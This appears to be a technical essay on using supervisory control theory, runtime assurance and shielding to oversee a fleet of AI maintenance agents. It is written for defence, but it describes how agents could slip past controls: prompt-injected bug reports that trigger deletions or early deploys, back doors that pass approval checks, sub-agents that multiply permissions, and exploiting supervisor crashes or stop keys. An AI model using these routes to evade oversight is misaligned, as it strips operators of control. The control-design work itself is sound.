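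For each condition, the engineer decides whether an action uses it up or only checks it. A deployment should use up its approval but only check that there is no freeze, since other agents need that condition too. A mark can also carry a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the approved version. The harness compares it with the digest of the version the agent is trying to deploy, so nobody can use an approval for one version to install another.

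Budgets work the same way. If each agent starts the hour with 100 marks and each tool call uses one, the harness rejects the 101st call. But this can block a job if the marks run out halfway through a database migration. The engineer should reserve some marks for the finishing steps or leave those steps to the stop controller.

Counting alone does not solve the freeze problem. A rollout may start while releases are allowed, and an incident, which the supervisor cannot prevent, may then change that condition. The engineer still needs the crossing-out procedure for conditions that an uncontrollable event can change.

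### Four checks on every proposed call

Gu and Zhu's harness executes a proposed call only if it passes four checks. The table gives an example of a call that each check would block in the billing group.

| Check | A call that fails it |
|---|---|
| The harness can match the call to an action in the Petri net | A request to use a tool that the net does not include |
| A validator accepts the details of the call | *Deploy* to a server that is not on the list for billing |
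| The net holds the marks that the action needs | *Deploy* without an unspent approval |
| The supervisor permits the action in the current state | *Promote* while a freeze is in force |

Gu and Zhu ran a simulation in which a script played the agent. It normally proposed the correct next step, but 15% of the time it proposed a legitimate step too early. They also varied how often it followed a hidden instruction to deploy immediately, from never to half the time. A classifier that looked for malicious proposals reduced the number of unauthorised deployments. But even with no hidden instructions, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment, because the script sometimes deployed too early and there was no malice for the classifier to detect. The four checks blocked every unauthorised deployment, and every run finished its task. On average, the checks refused about 1.5 harmless but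 premature proposals per run, plus any that followed the hidden instruction.

The zero follows from the rule that a deployment needs an approval, so the simulation mainly shows how little the checks interfered. A real model might do worse than the script by abandoning the task after a refusal. The checks also verify little about the content of a call. If an agent hides a back door in a change and a reviewer approves it, the deployment passes all four checks. The proof applies to the real system only under four assumptions, including complete mediation (no consequential action bypasses the harness).

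### When a refused agent tries again

In the classical theory, a refused event does not occur. But a refused agent may try again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu call a supervisor more intrusive the more refusals or extra calls it causes. They show that the most permissive supervisor can be far more intrusive than a stricter one that is equally safe.

Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a billing error. It can read the company's logs or a public bug tracker, where a stranger has hidden an instruction to delete customer records. Reading the tracker is safe as long as the supervisor refuses every deletion, so the most permissive supervisor lets the agent read it. Say the agent chooses the tracker half the time and 99% of its proposals after reading it are deletions. By Gu and Zhu's formula, an agent that reads the tracker receives 99 refusals on average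 before it moves on, or 49.5 per run once runs that used the logs are included. A supervisor that refuses access to the tracker causes only one refusal per run on average. That average stays at one as the share of deletions approaches 100%, while the most permissive supervisor's average grows without limit.

In practice the company would limit the number of calls. With a limit of 20, the agent would run out of calls before finishing in about 41% of runs under the permissive supervisor, and in about one run in a million under the stricter one.

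To solve this, Gu and Zhu estimate how likely the agent is to propose each action in each state, then compute the expected number of refusals or calls from each state to the end of the task. Their refined supervisor refuses a safe action if permitting it would lead to more refusals or calls on average than refusing it. The refinement only removes permissions from a supervisor that is already safe, so a bad estimate can make the supervisor slow but not unsafe. In one of their examples, a wrong estimate leads to a supervisor that needs 100 calls on average, while the most permissive one needs 2.

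They illustrate the trade-off with a release agent that must run tests and a security scan, in either order. While both are pending, the agent proposes each with probability 0.425 and makes a useless proposal with probability 0.15. If the scan is done first, it then proposes the tests with probability 0.85. If the tests are done first, it asks to deploy prematurely with probability *h*, perhaps because of a hidden instruction, and proposes the scan with probability 1 − *h*.

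Now suppose the agent proposes the tests first. An action with probability *p* takes 1/*p* proposals on average. If the supervisor permits the tests, the agent needs another 1/(1 − *h*) proposals to get to the scan. If the supervisor refuses, the agent needs 1/0.425 proposals to get to the scan and then 1/0.85 to get back to the tests, or 60/17 in total. Refusing is therefore better if

1/(1 − *h*) > 60/17, which means *h* > 43/60, or about 72%.

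When *h* is 90%, premature requests add about 4.4 refusals per run under the most permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the refined one. When *h* is 98%, the first figure rises to 24.4 and the second stays at 1.2. The threshold of 43/60 applies only to these invented probabilities, and a company would have to estimate the real probabilities from its own agents' records.

The calculation assumes that a refused agent proposes again with the same probabilities as before, which is doubtful for a model that reads the error message. It also assumes that the harness does not tell the agent what is permitted. Telling it might prevent many refusals, but an attacker who controlled the agent would then immediately learn what they could otherwise discover only by trying calls one at a time. For most of the fleet's work, the company could reasonably start with the most permissive supervisor and tighten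 it where the records contain long runs of refusals.

### Making a halt happen

So far the supervisor has only refused events, and in the classical theory it cannot make one occur. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, cite an old objection that most real systems respond to commands and do not generate events on their own. An agent does propose actions on its own, so the classical theory suits its tool calls quite well. It does not suit a shutdown, because refusing every call only prevents the agent from starting anything new through its tools. The supervisor still cannot end the agent's process or cancel an installation scheduled for 14:30.

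Gu and Zhu's one-phase rollout shows the difference. Their model included an *abort* action that could discard a rollout caught by a freeze, but the computation still allowed no release to start, because the supervisor could permit the abort but not ensure that it happened before the rollout completed.

To handle such cases, Golaszewski and Ramadge extended the theory to forced events in *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events* (1987). Reniers and Cai give an algorithm for a general version of the problem. They call an event forcible if the supervisor can make it occur ahead of other events, whether or not the supervisor can also prevent it. For example, a controller can force a plane to land within a certain time, but cannot keep it from landing eventually.

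Forcible events change step 2 of the procedure. A state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a crossed-out state can now stay if a forcible event leads from it to a remaining state. The supervisor must then force an event there and block all other events. The engineer keeps a list of these states, because each must be crossed out if a later round crosses out every state that its forced events lead to. The computing time grows at the same rate as before.

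Forcing can make a supervisor more permissive. Reniers and Cai describe a factory with two machines and room for only one part between them. In some states, an ordinary supervisor has to keep the first machine from starting, but a supervisor that can force the second machine to start or undergo repair can let the first run.

The same applies to the one-step rollout. If *cancel* is a forcible event that leads from "rolling out, frozen" to "handed over", both "rolling out" states stay on the list and releases can start. But this works only if the cancellation always arrives before the rollout completes. If a stop order takes a minute to reach the deployment service and the last installation finishes ten seconds after the incident, the release goes live during the freeze, which is impossible in the model. The two-phase rollout does not depend on this timing. Without a *promote* call, the release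 stays staged, even if every message from the supervisor is lost. The company should therefore force events only where refusal is not enough.

Where the supervisor does rely on forcing, it needs a model that includes time. In *Networked Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2021), the clock's next tick is an event, and a forcible event can come before it. An engineer could use such a model to check whether a cancellation that takes two ticks always finishes before an installation that takes at least three.

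For a general shutdown, the engineer adds a *halt* event to every state from which work could continue. Forcing *halt* in the fleet means sending an order to the stop controller. The event must lead to the safe state that the company chose for what the agent is doing. From "staged", for example, *halt* can leave the prepared version in place and block *promote*.

If every state has a forcible *halt* event that leads directly to a safe, finished state, the procedure crosses out only the forbidden states. Every state is also nonblocking, because halting counts as a way to finish. The model would then pass even if its agents could never complete a release or if safety depended on a halt order always arriving in time. To avoid this, the engineer can first run the computation without *halt* to see which jobs can finish safely through refusals alone. A second run with *halt* then shows which additional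 states are safe only if the stop controller is fast enough. The company has to test the controller's speed in those states.

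## Arranging supervisors in levels

The release agent in the worked example had only a few states. Suppose the harness instead records each maintenance agent as being in one of eight states: reading, editing, testing, waiting for approval, deploying, migrating a database, sending a message, or halted. Two agents then have 64 joint states, a group of 20 has 8²⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁸), and the fleet of 120 has about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸, more than any computer could list. Even for one group, a computer that examined a billion states a second would need more than 36 years to go through the list once, and the crossing-out procedure goes through it repeatedly.

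If the agents never affected one another, the company could give each one a separate supervisor with eight states. The joint states matter because some rules link agents, such as a rule that only one agent at a time may migrate the customer accounts table. Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, found it very unlikely that a fast general method exists for such problems. In general, the list of states grows exponentially with the total number of components and rules. Even deciding whether a suitable supervisor exists is PSPACE-complete, according to *PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems* (2005). This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size.

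These results concern the worst case, and a particular fleet may be easier. If the 20 agents in a group are interchangeable, the supervisor only needs to track how many are in each state, which reduces the number of combined states from 1.2 × 10¹⁸ to 888,030. But this doesn't work when it matters which agent has locked the table. Engineers therefore usually split the supervisor into smaller ones, and there are three main ways to do it.

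### One supervisor for each rule

In modular supervision, each rule has its own supervisor, and a call goes ahead only if all of them permit it. The supervisor for the accounts table needs just 21 states, one for when the table is free and one for each of the 20 agents that can hold it.

The combination is safe, since every refusal stands, but it can get stuck. Suppose a second supervisor lets only one agent at a time use the test server, and a migration needs both the table and the server. Agent 1 takes the table while agent 2 takes the server. The server's supervisor then refuses agent 1 and the table's supervisor refuses agent 2, so neither agent can finish, even though each supervisor is nonblocking on its own. The engineer can fix this with a third rule that every agent must take the table before the server.

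To find such conflicts, the engineer has to examine the supervisors together, which brings back some of the joint states. The holders of the table and the server can combine in only 441 ways, but with dozens of rules there are again too many combinations to examine.

The engineer can sometimes skip this check. *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023) gives a condition for systems with one supervisor per component, where the supervisors can observe every event. If the overall rule splits into a rule for each component, and every event that components share is controllable, the separate supervisors together permit exactly what the best single supervisor would. Two groups that share only *deploy* calls could meet this condition. A company-wide freeze does not meet it, because the incident that triggers the freeze is an uncontrollable event shared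 by all the groups.

### Supervisors that observe only some events

The six group supervisors also differ in what they can observe. Rudie and Wonham (1992) studied this arrangement, called decentralised supervision, in *Think globally, act locally*. The local supervisors must enforce a rule about the whole system, but each observes some of the events and can refuse some of the calls.

Suppose group 4 maintains the order system, which exchanges data with billing. Nobody has tested the two new versions together, so only one of groups 3 and 4 may release today. Each group's supervisor observes and controls only its own group. If group 3 releases first, group 4's supervisor should block group 4's release, but it can't detect that group 3 has released.

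The missing property is co-observability. Komenda and Masopust (2015) explain in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* that whenever an event would break the rule, at least one supervisor must be able to refuse it based on its own observations, without ever refusing the event in a permitted situation that looks the same to that supervisor. In Rudie and Wonham's design, a supervisor in doubt permits the event, because co-observability ensures that another supervisor will refuse it if necessary. In the example, no other supervisor can, so both releases go ahead. If both supervisors refused when in doubt, neither group could ever release.

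Komenda and Masopust solve the problem by having supervisors report some events to one another. Their method computes which extra events each supervisor needs and guarantees co-observability as long as the resulting supervisors do not block each other. But messages take time to arrive, so if both groups try to release within the same second, each supervisor may give permission before it receives the other's report. A safer solution for the company is a single release permit that only one group can hold at a time. Each supervisor can then decide by checking whether its group has the permit.

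Decentralised supervision also does not always have a single best solution. In *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016) explain that this is because combining two co-observable behaviours may produce one that is not co-observable. For instance, the two supervisors could enforce "only group 3 may release" or "only group 4 may release", but without communication they cannot enforce "either may release, but not both". Cai and colleagues propose a stricter condition under which a largest solution always exists and an algorithm can find it. Under this condition, the company would give up some permissible releases.

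Some questions about multiple supervisors are also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, considered whether observers can jointly tell permitted sequences of events from forbidden ones. An algorithm can always determine this for one observer, but not for two or more. Tripakis also showed that a related control problem is undecidable. Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, found the control problem undecidable when designers may combine the supervisors' decisions in any way. It becomes decidable in Rudie and Wonham's design if the engineer specifies exactly which behaviour the supervisors should allow. Komenda and Masopust report that the problem is undecidable again if the engineer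 instead asks for any nonblocking behaviour that stays within a safety rule.

These results rule out a general design tool, but the company can still check a particular design. Engineers can write the supervisors as finite automata, combine them with a finite model of the fleet, and look for violations, if the model is small enough. The company should therefore choose a design simple enough to check, such as the single permit.

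### Summaries for the level above

Hierarchical supervision reduces what the upper supervisor has to consider. *On the consistency of hierarchical supervision in discrete-event systems* (Zhong and Wonham, 1990) describes an operator that controls a detailed model of the real system and a manager that controls a simplified one. The manager sends commands to the operator and receives information back. The paper's requirement of hierarchical consistency relates the behaviour the manager specifies to what the operator can produce. In the maintenance fleet, each group supervisor is an operator and the fleet supervisor is the manager.

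A bad summary can make the manager's decisions unsafe. Suppose a group supervisor reports "idle" when none of its agents is running a tool, and the fleet supervisor lets group 4 restructure the accounts table whenever group 3 is idle. The following two situations produce the same report:

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 3's agents | None is running a tool | None is running a tool |
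| Jobs at the deployment service | None | An installation on 39 billing servers at 14:30 |
| Report to the fleet supervisor | Idle | Idle |
| If group 4 starts at 14:20 | The migration finishes undisturbed | New billing software starts writing to a half-converted table |

No rule based on this report can distinguish the two situations, so the fleet supervisor would have to refuse the migration in both or allow it in both. Splitting "idle" into "idle, nothing pending" and "idle, jobs pending" fixes this. More generally, two detailed states may share a summary only if every command from above is equally safe in both.

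The summary must also be right about what the group can do next. If group 3 reports "ready to release" while its only tester is waiting for a broken server, the fleet supervisor may hold the other groups back for a release that never happens. Hierarchical supervision theorists call this condition the observer property. It requires that the group can reach, from its current detailed state, whatever the summary shows as possible next. *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022) lists this among the conditions developed for hierarchies with full observation, and explains that these conditions are insufficient when the lower supervisor misses some events.

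For such cases, researchers use conditions that compare what the two levels can observe. One requires that if two summarised histories look the same to the upper level, they must have detailed versions that look the same to the lower level. Miao, Komenda and colleagues (2026), in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, proved that no algorithm can check this condition, or a stricter variant of it, for every system, even when systems are limited to five kinds of event.

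Miao and colleagues also identify a class of systems that an algorithm can check, although the check still requires a lot of computation in the worst case. In these systems, every loop contains at least one event that the lower level can observe and that the summary includes. An agent that edits and tests the same file all night without triggering a reported event would violate this restriction. The company could meet it by having the harness report each new attempt to both levels.

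Leduc, Lawford and Wonham (2005), in *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control*, avoid much of the difficulty by restricting how the levels communicate. The upper level sends each subsystem requests from a fixed list, and the subsystem replies from another fixed list. Engineers can then check each condition for safety and nonblocking using one subsystem and its interface at a time, without building the complete model.

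The test case for the method was a model of an automated factory with three assembly stations and four transport units, which required 181 automata. An assembly station's interface reports whether the work succeeded or the robot broke down, but leaves out the movements of the robot and its sensors. The check took 25 minutes on a 750 MHz computer and showed that the whole factory was nonblocking. A conventional check of the complete model soon ran out of memory.

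However, supervisors cannot use details hidden behind an interface, so they may have to forbid actions that a better-informed supervisor could permit. The interfaces must also be much smaller than the subsystems behind them. In the worst case, the upper level's task still grows exponentially with the number of subsystems.

The reduction would be large for the maintenance fleet. If each group's interface had eight states, six groups would have 8⁶ = 262,144 joint states, which a computer can easily list. Each group supervisor still has to handle 20 agents. If it only has to count how many are working alone, using something shared, or halted, there are 231 combinations. It can track the table and the test server separately, because it matters which agent holds each of them.

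### Who decides what in the maintenance fleet

At the lowest level, each agent has its own small supervisor, in a part of the harness that the agent cannot change. The supervisor applies the four checks to every call and passes upward only the calls that affect something shared. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Level | Decides | Answers within | If the level above is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
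| Agent's own supervisor | Whether a call fits the agent's job and has the approvals it needs | 0.1 seconds | Permits reading, testing and edits to the agent's own branch, plus listed finishing steps. Refuses everything else |
| Group supervisor | Who may use the group's tables and test servers, and which of its releases goes first | 1 second | Lets current jobs reach a safe state, but starts no release once its permit expires |
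| Fleet supervisor | Which groups hold release permits, whether a freeze applies, and how many sub-agents may run | 10 seconds | Keeps every freeze and hold in force, and refuses whatever needs a person |
| Person on duty | Irreversible actions above a set limit, lifting a hold, and changes to the rules | 15 minutes | A deputy takes over. After an hour the request lapses, and the job goes into a queue for the next shift |

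An agent makes a call every 36 seconds on average, so a local check that takes a tenth of a second hardly slows it down. If one call in 100 goes to the fleet supervisor and one in 1,000 goes to a person, the fleet supervisor decides two calls a minute and the person decides 12 an hour. At two minutes per call, this takes the person 24 minutes of each hour.

The release permit in the table is a lease, a permission that expires unless someone renews it. Suppose the fleet supervisor renews group 3's permit every 30 seconds and each renewal lasts a minute. If the renewals stop, the group can't start a new release more than a minute after the last one. The group supervisor does not need to find out why the renewals stopped. A rollout that has already started still goes to its safe state.

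Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to assume someone authorised the tasks delegated to them, and note that information about a task may be spread over several agents' contexts, with no record of the whole. A sub-agent's calls should therefore go through the same group supervisor as those of the agent that started it, and draw on that agent's permissions and budget. Otherwise an agent with permission for one deployment could start ten sub-agents and make ten deployments.

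Stopping agents should require less authority than restarting them. Each level can halt anything below it without approval, but only the level that ordered the halt, or a higher one, can lift it. If agents could lift their group supervisor's hold on the billing rollout, an agent that considered the fault repaired could restart the installation before anyone had checked.

### Erlang's supervision trees

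Software engineers have used a similar hierarchy for decades. Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed in the 1980s for telephone exchanges, divides a program into many small processes with separate memories. Some of these processes, called supervisors, start other processes and restart them after a crash. Supervisors can also supervise other supervisors, forming a tree. Unlike the supervisors described so far, an Erlang supervisor does not judge a process's individual actions.

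The programmer chooses a restart strategy for each supervisor. Under *one for one*, the supervisor restarts only the process that crashed, which suits agents working on unrelated bugs. Under *one for all*, it stops and restarts all its processes, because the others may depend on data that the crashed one held. Under *rest for one*, it restarts the crashed process and any started after it. For example, if a program that reads billing logs crashes, the programs started later to analyse its output also restart, but the database connection opened earlier stays open.

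Each supervisor also has a restart limit, by default one restart in five seconds. If its processes crash more often than that, the supervisor shuts down all of them and then itself. The supervisor above treats this as a crash in one of its own processes and may restart that whole branch of the tree. If it exceeds its own restart limit, it shuts down in the same way. A fault that a local restart cannot fix therefore reaches a supervisor that can restart more of the system.

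Restart limits at different levels multiply. Suppose a group supervisor and the fleet supervisor each allow three restarts, and a process crashes immediately every time. The process starts four times before the group supervisor gives up. The fleet supervisor then restarts the group three times, with four starts each time, so the process starts 16 times in all. If it sends a customer the same faulty e-mail before each crash, the customer gets 16 copies.

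Restarting a crashed process often works because many crashes come from a rare coincidence of timing or from corrupted data in memory. The new process starts from a known state, and the coincidence probably won't recur. A misbehaving agent, by contrast, may not crash at all, in which case Erlang's mechanism has nothing to detect. A restarted agent also has the same model and instructions, so if a hidden instruction in a bug report caused the misbehavior, the agent will probably read that report again. Restoring its saved context would bring the instruction back even sooner. Restarting the agent also doesn't cancel jobs it has already scheduled.

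The company should therefore use automatic restarts only for failures such as a lost connection or a crashed harness, and only for work that it can safely repeat. Erlang lets programmers mark a process as *temporary*, so that its supervisor never restarts it. This is the right setting for any agent that a supervisor or a person has stopped for its behaviour. The restart limit should also apply to the job as a whole, even when a new agent takes it over, because otherwise a bug report that has misled one agent can go to the next.

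### When a supervisor fails

Supervisors are programs, so they can crash or lose their connections. If a harness executes every call that the supervisor doesn't refuse, an agent gets more freedom when its supervisor fails, and an attacker has a reason to make the supervisor fail. The harness should instead execute a call only if the supervisor explicitly permits it.

This differs from the default in Rudie and Wonham's design, where an unsure supervisor permits a call and relies on another to refuse it if necessary. If the other supervisor has crashed, the call goes through. A fleet that uses this design should therefore require explicit permission from every supervisor concerned. An unsure supervisor would still give permission, but a crashed one could not, so the call would be blocked.

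Refusing by default limits what agents can do whenever their group supervisor is down. A group supervisor that is down for 0.1% of the year is down for almost nine hours, during which its 20 agents can do little beyond reading, testing and editing their own branches. An agent in the middle of a database migration can still complete its current batch, because its own supervisor may permit the listed finishing steps.

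A standby supervisor shortens the interruption when the main supervisor crashes, but it needs an up-to-date copy of the records. Suppose the main supervisor permits a deployment at 14:00:03 and then crashes, while the standby's copy dates from 14:00:00. That copy still lists the approval as unused, so the standby would permit the same deployment again. To prevent this, the main supervisor should save each decision in its own records and the standby's before it gives permission. Every deployment then has to wait until both records are saved.

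If a broken network connection stops messages from the main supervisor reaching the standby supervisor, the standby may take over while the main one is still running. Each could then let a different agent migrate the same accounts table. One common solution is to run three copies of the supervisor and let one act only when two of the three agree. Since three copies cannot form two separate majorities, only one side of the break can give new permissions. Each takeover also gets a higher number than the last, and the database rejects permissions that carry an earlier number.

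None of this helps much if all the copies have the same defect. A malformed request that crashes the main supervisor will also crash an identical standby when the agent resends it, and every copy will apply the same wrong rule. For a few irreversible actions, the company could require a second, independently written check. This would catch some actions that the supervisor wrongly permits, but it would also block more actions that should be allowed.

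### One stop for the whole fleet

A tree with one supervisor at the top has an obvious place for a control that stops the whole fleet. This control would help if a fault in the shared model affected all 120 agents at once, but using it by mistake would also stop all 120. Suppose each of the six group supervisors wrongly detects an emergency once in 100 days. If each can stop only its own group, these errors cause 120 agent interruptions in that period. If each can stop the whole fleet, they cause 720, and each error stops work in all six groups at the same time.

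An attacker with the fleet supervisor's key could also trigger the stop. They could shut down the agents repairing the billing system during an incident, or threaten to repeat the stop until the company paid. A stop order therefore needs a signature that the stop controller can verify. But if only one person has the key, the company cannot stop the fleet when that person is asleep.

The company can reduce this conflict by making the easiest stop to trigger the least destructive one. Any engineer on duty could order a fleet-wide hold, which blocks new *deploy*, *write* and *message* calls but allows reading, testing and listed finishing steps. A mistaken hold delays some work until a named person lifts it. Ending every process and revoking every key could require two people, or one person if the hold has failed. Finding the second person takes time in a real emergency, but the hold is already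 in force during the search.

The stop also has to work when the fleet supervisor, at the top of the tree, fails. If every order passes through it, a crash or an intruder there can block a stop as easily as trigger one. Each group therefore needs its own stop, with a separate key and a separate route to the stop controller. Six people, or one person working through a list, can then stop the fleet group by group.

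## Guarding an agent whose internal states cannot be listed

The eight states in the previous calculation are labels that the harness assigns, and they are of little use for predicting what a model will do next. The model's next action depends on its whole transcript, which contains every instruction, tool call and result so far. A transcript might hold 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the model's vocabulary also has 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts of that length, compared with 2 × 10¹⁰⁸ joint states for the labelled fleet.

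Most of these transcripts are gibberish that no agent will ever read, but the rest are still too many to list, because customers can word even a single bug report in so many ways. Nobody knows in advance which changes of wording will make the model act differently, so an engineer can't safely merge similar transcripts into one state the way the group supervisor merged interchangeable agents.

### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

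A proof can cover many states at once. A language model is a neural network, a long calculation with millions or billions of fixed numbers, called parameters, that come from training. The developer knows all these numbers, so one could try to prove something about the calculation itself. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) contrasts this approach, called formal verification, with testing, because it proves a property for every input in a given region, while a test checks one input.

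Verifiers handle infinitely many inputs by calculating with ranges. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then adds the results. Each result lies between −2 and 2, so a verifier that keeps only these ranges calculates that the total lies between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so the total is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The verifier's range is correct but twice as wide as necessary, and such excesses can grow from layer to layer. Better methods track how each result depends on the inputs. If the range is still too wide, they split the input region and examine the parts separately, which can take exponential time. The problem is NP-complete even for networks built from one of the simplest common units, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

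*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports what the best verification tools can do. The largest network classifies images and has 138 million parameters. The transformers, which share their basic design with language models, are far smaller. Those in the vision-transformer benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. A network that sorts sentences into two classes has about 4,000 parameters, and a separate model, which the proof does not cover, first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. For six image classifiers, the winning tool left 2,994 of 60,000 verification tasks unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample.

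OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as those vision transformers. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their current frontier models.

Work on language models themselves has covered only parts of small, old models. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each token draws on the others. Finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard when the tokens can vary within boxes, even with only two tokens. Ataei's approximate bounds for GPT-2 small (2019) were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of a standard method, but they apply to each head separately and don't bound what the model will write. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), researchers replaced one mechanism in a model of GPT-2's size with a short program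 and proved properties of it for 1,280 fixed prompts. They state that the result "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

The main difficulty would remain even with faster tools. Most of the competition's tasks involve checking whether an output stays within limits when the inputs vary within a stated range. A company that wants to prove that the agent never deploys an unapproved version would have to cover every bug report that anyone might write. If it replaced the model a few months later, it would have to start again.

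### A simple controller behind a complex one

The alternative is to guard what passes between the model and its tools, as the supervisors described earlier do, without proving anything about the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) recommends this approach, which dates back to computer security work in the 1970s.

Control engineers developed a similar design, the Simplex architecture, for machines that cannot simply do nothing. Sha introduces the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs for sorting a list, a slow one that has been verified and a fast one that nobody has been able to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, then checks their order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the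 list instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

It may be impossible to check whether a command to a physical machine is correct, so Sha instead checks whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies this to neural networks that control a pendulum and a small rover. The untrusted network normally controls the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to a simple, trusted controller when the network's behaviour becomes dangerous. The trusted controller may do little more than stop the machine. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 also has two controllers. The normal one is new and complex, and the second is based on the older 747's. The plane should fly only within limits that the second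 controller could handle.

The switch must happen while the trusted controller can still recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it will, whatever the driver does. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 125 metres to stop, plus another 22 if the brakes respond after half a second. The switching rule must therefore act about 147 metres from the wall. The crossing-out procedure removed "rolling out, open" for the same reason.

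Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Without needing any information about why the pilot had stopped responding, an automatic system detected that the plane was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

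Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces it to Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they replace the primary controller, and that the proof gets no harder when that controller becomes more complex. They add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system and does not justify using a primary controller that nobody has reason to trust.

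The maintenance company could use the same design for a database migration. Suppose an agent in group 3 converts the billing records at night, when the billing system is closed until 06:00, and a tested script can restore the old records in 20 minutes. The supervisor could let the agent work by any method until 05:30, then stop it and run the script if the migration is incomplete. Until then, it would also refuse to let the agent delete the old records, since the script needs them. Sha's conditions for the trusted part apply to the script, which must be safe from corruption by the agent, finish in time, and work whatever state the agent has left the system in. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching repeatedly between controllers can make a system unstable, so the company should let only a person return the job to the agent.

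A fallback of this kind is often unavailable. Aircraft designers can calculate how quickly a diving plane can pull up, but nobody has comparable equations for the effects of tool calls. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), safe switching depends on how engineers define the region of states from which the fallback can recover. If they overestimate that region, the switch comes too late. Once an e-mail passes its commit point, no fallback can undo it. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), it is an open problem how to adapt these methods to language-model agents, whose failures differ from the hardware faults and explicit logic errors that engineers are used to.

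### From switching to shielding

A simple program can restore a database but can't take over investigating a billing error, so the model has to keep control for most of the fleet's work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes switching, which transfers control to the trusted controller, from shielding, which rejects or modifies individual actions and lets the untrusted controller continue.

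The term "shield" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. This is risky if some of those actions do real damage. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) computed a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the learner's surroundings. The shield either gave the learner a list of safe actions or corrected an unsafe choice. It worked without information about how the learner made its choices, but computing it required a model of the surroundings, which a company would not usually have for its tools.

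In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) estimate this model from ordinary logs. Their shield comes with a certificate, an upper limit on the probability that an agent does irreversible harm during a task of at most *T* steps.

The model reads the whole transcript, but the shield uses only a few true-or-false facts, called predicates, that an engineer chooses. For a release agent, these might include "this version has an approval" and "a freeze is in force". Ten predicates give at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abstract states, however long the transcript becomes. The actions are also limited to a short list of tool-call types, including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. For each abstract state, the shield lists the permitted actions, always including HALT.

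The certificate depends on four assumptions:

- The current abstract state and the action determine the probabilities of the next abstract state. Nothing else in the transcript affects them.
- Harm is permanent, so a task that enters an unsafe state stays there.
- HALT leads from every other state to a safe state that the task never leaves. Mathematicians call such a state absorbing.
- The same call in the same abstract state has the same possible effects, whichever model made it.

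The assumption about the transcript is probably the hardest to satisfy. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a $4,800 transfer that looks normal by itself but is part of a fraud if it is the fifth to the same destination. A shield could catch this only if one of its predicates recorded the earlier transfers. Baheri and Wei offer a test that can reveal a missing predicate but cannot prove that none is missing.

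The assumption about HALT fails during a database migration unless the company treats each batch of records as a single action that the harness either completes or reverses.

### Estimating the effects of a tool call

Baheri and Wei call each pair of an abstract state and an action a row. For each row, an engineer lists the abstract states that could follow, and the logs provide an estimate of how often each one does. The usual formulas for the margin of error on these estimates assume a fixed number of independent samples, but how often an agent reaches a given row depends on what happened earlier. Baheri and Wei therefore fix the number of samples for each row before anyone looks at the logs, and discard any extra. If a row has too few samples, the calculation uses only the list of possible next states.

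For the other rows, the margin, or radius, is

β = √((2/*n*) × ln((2ᵏ − 2) × *R*/δ)),

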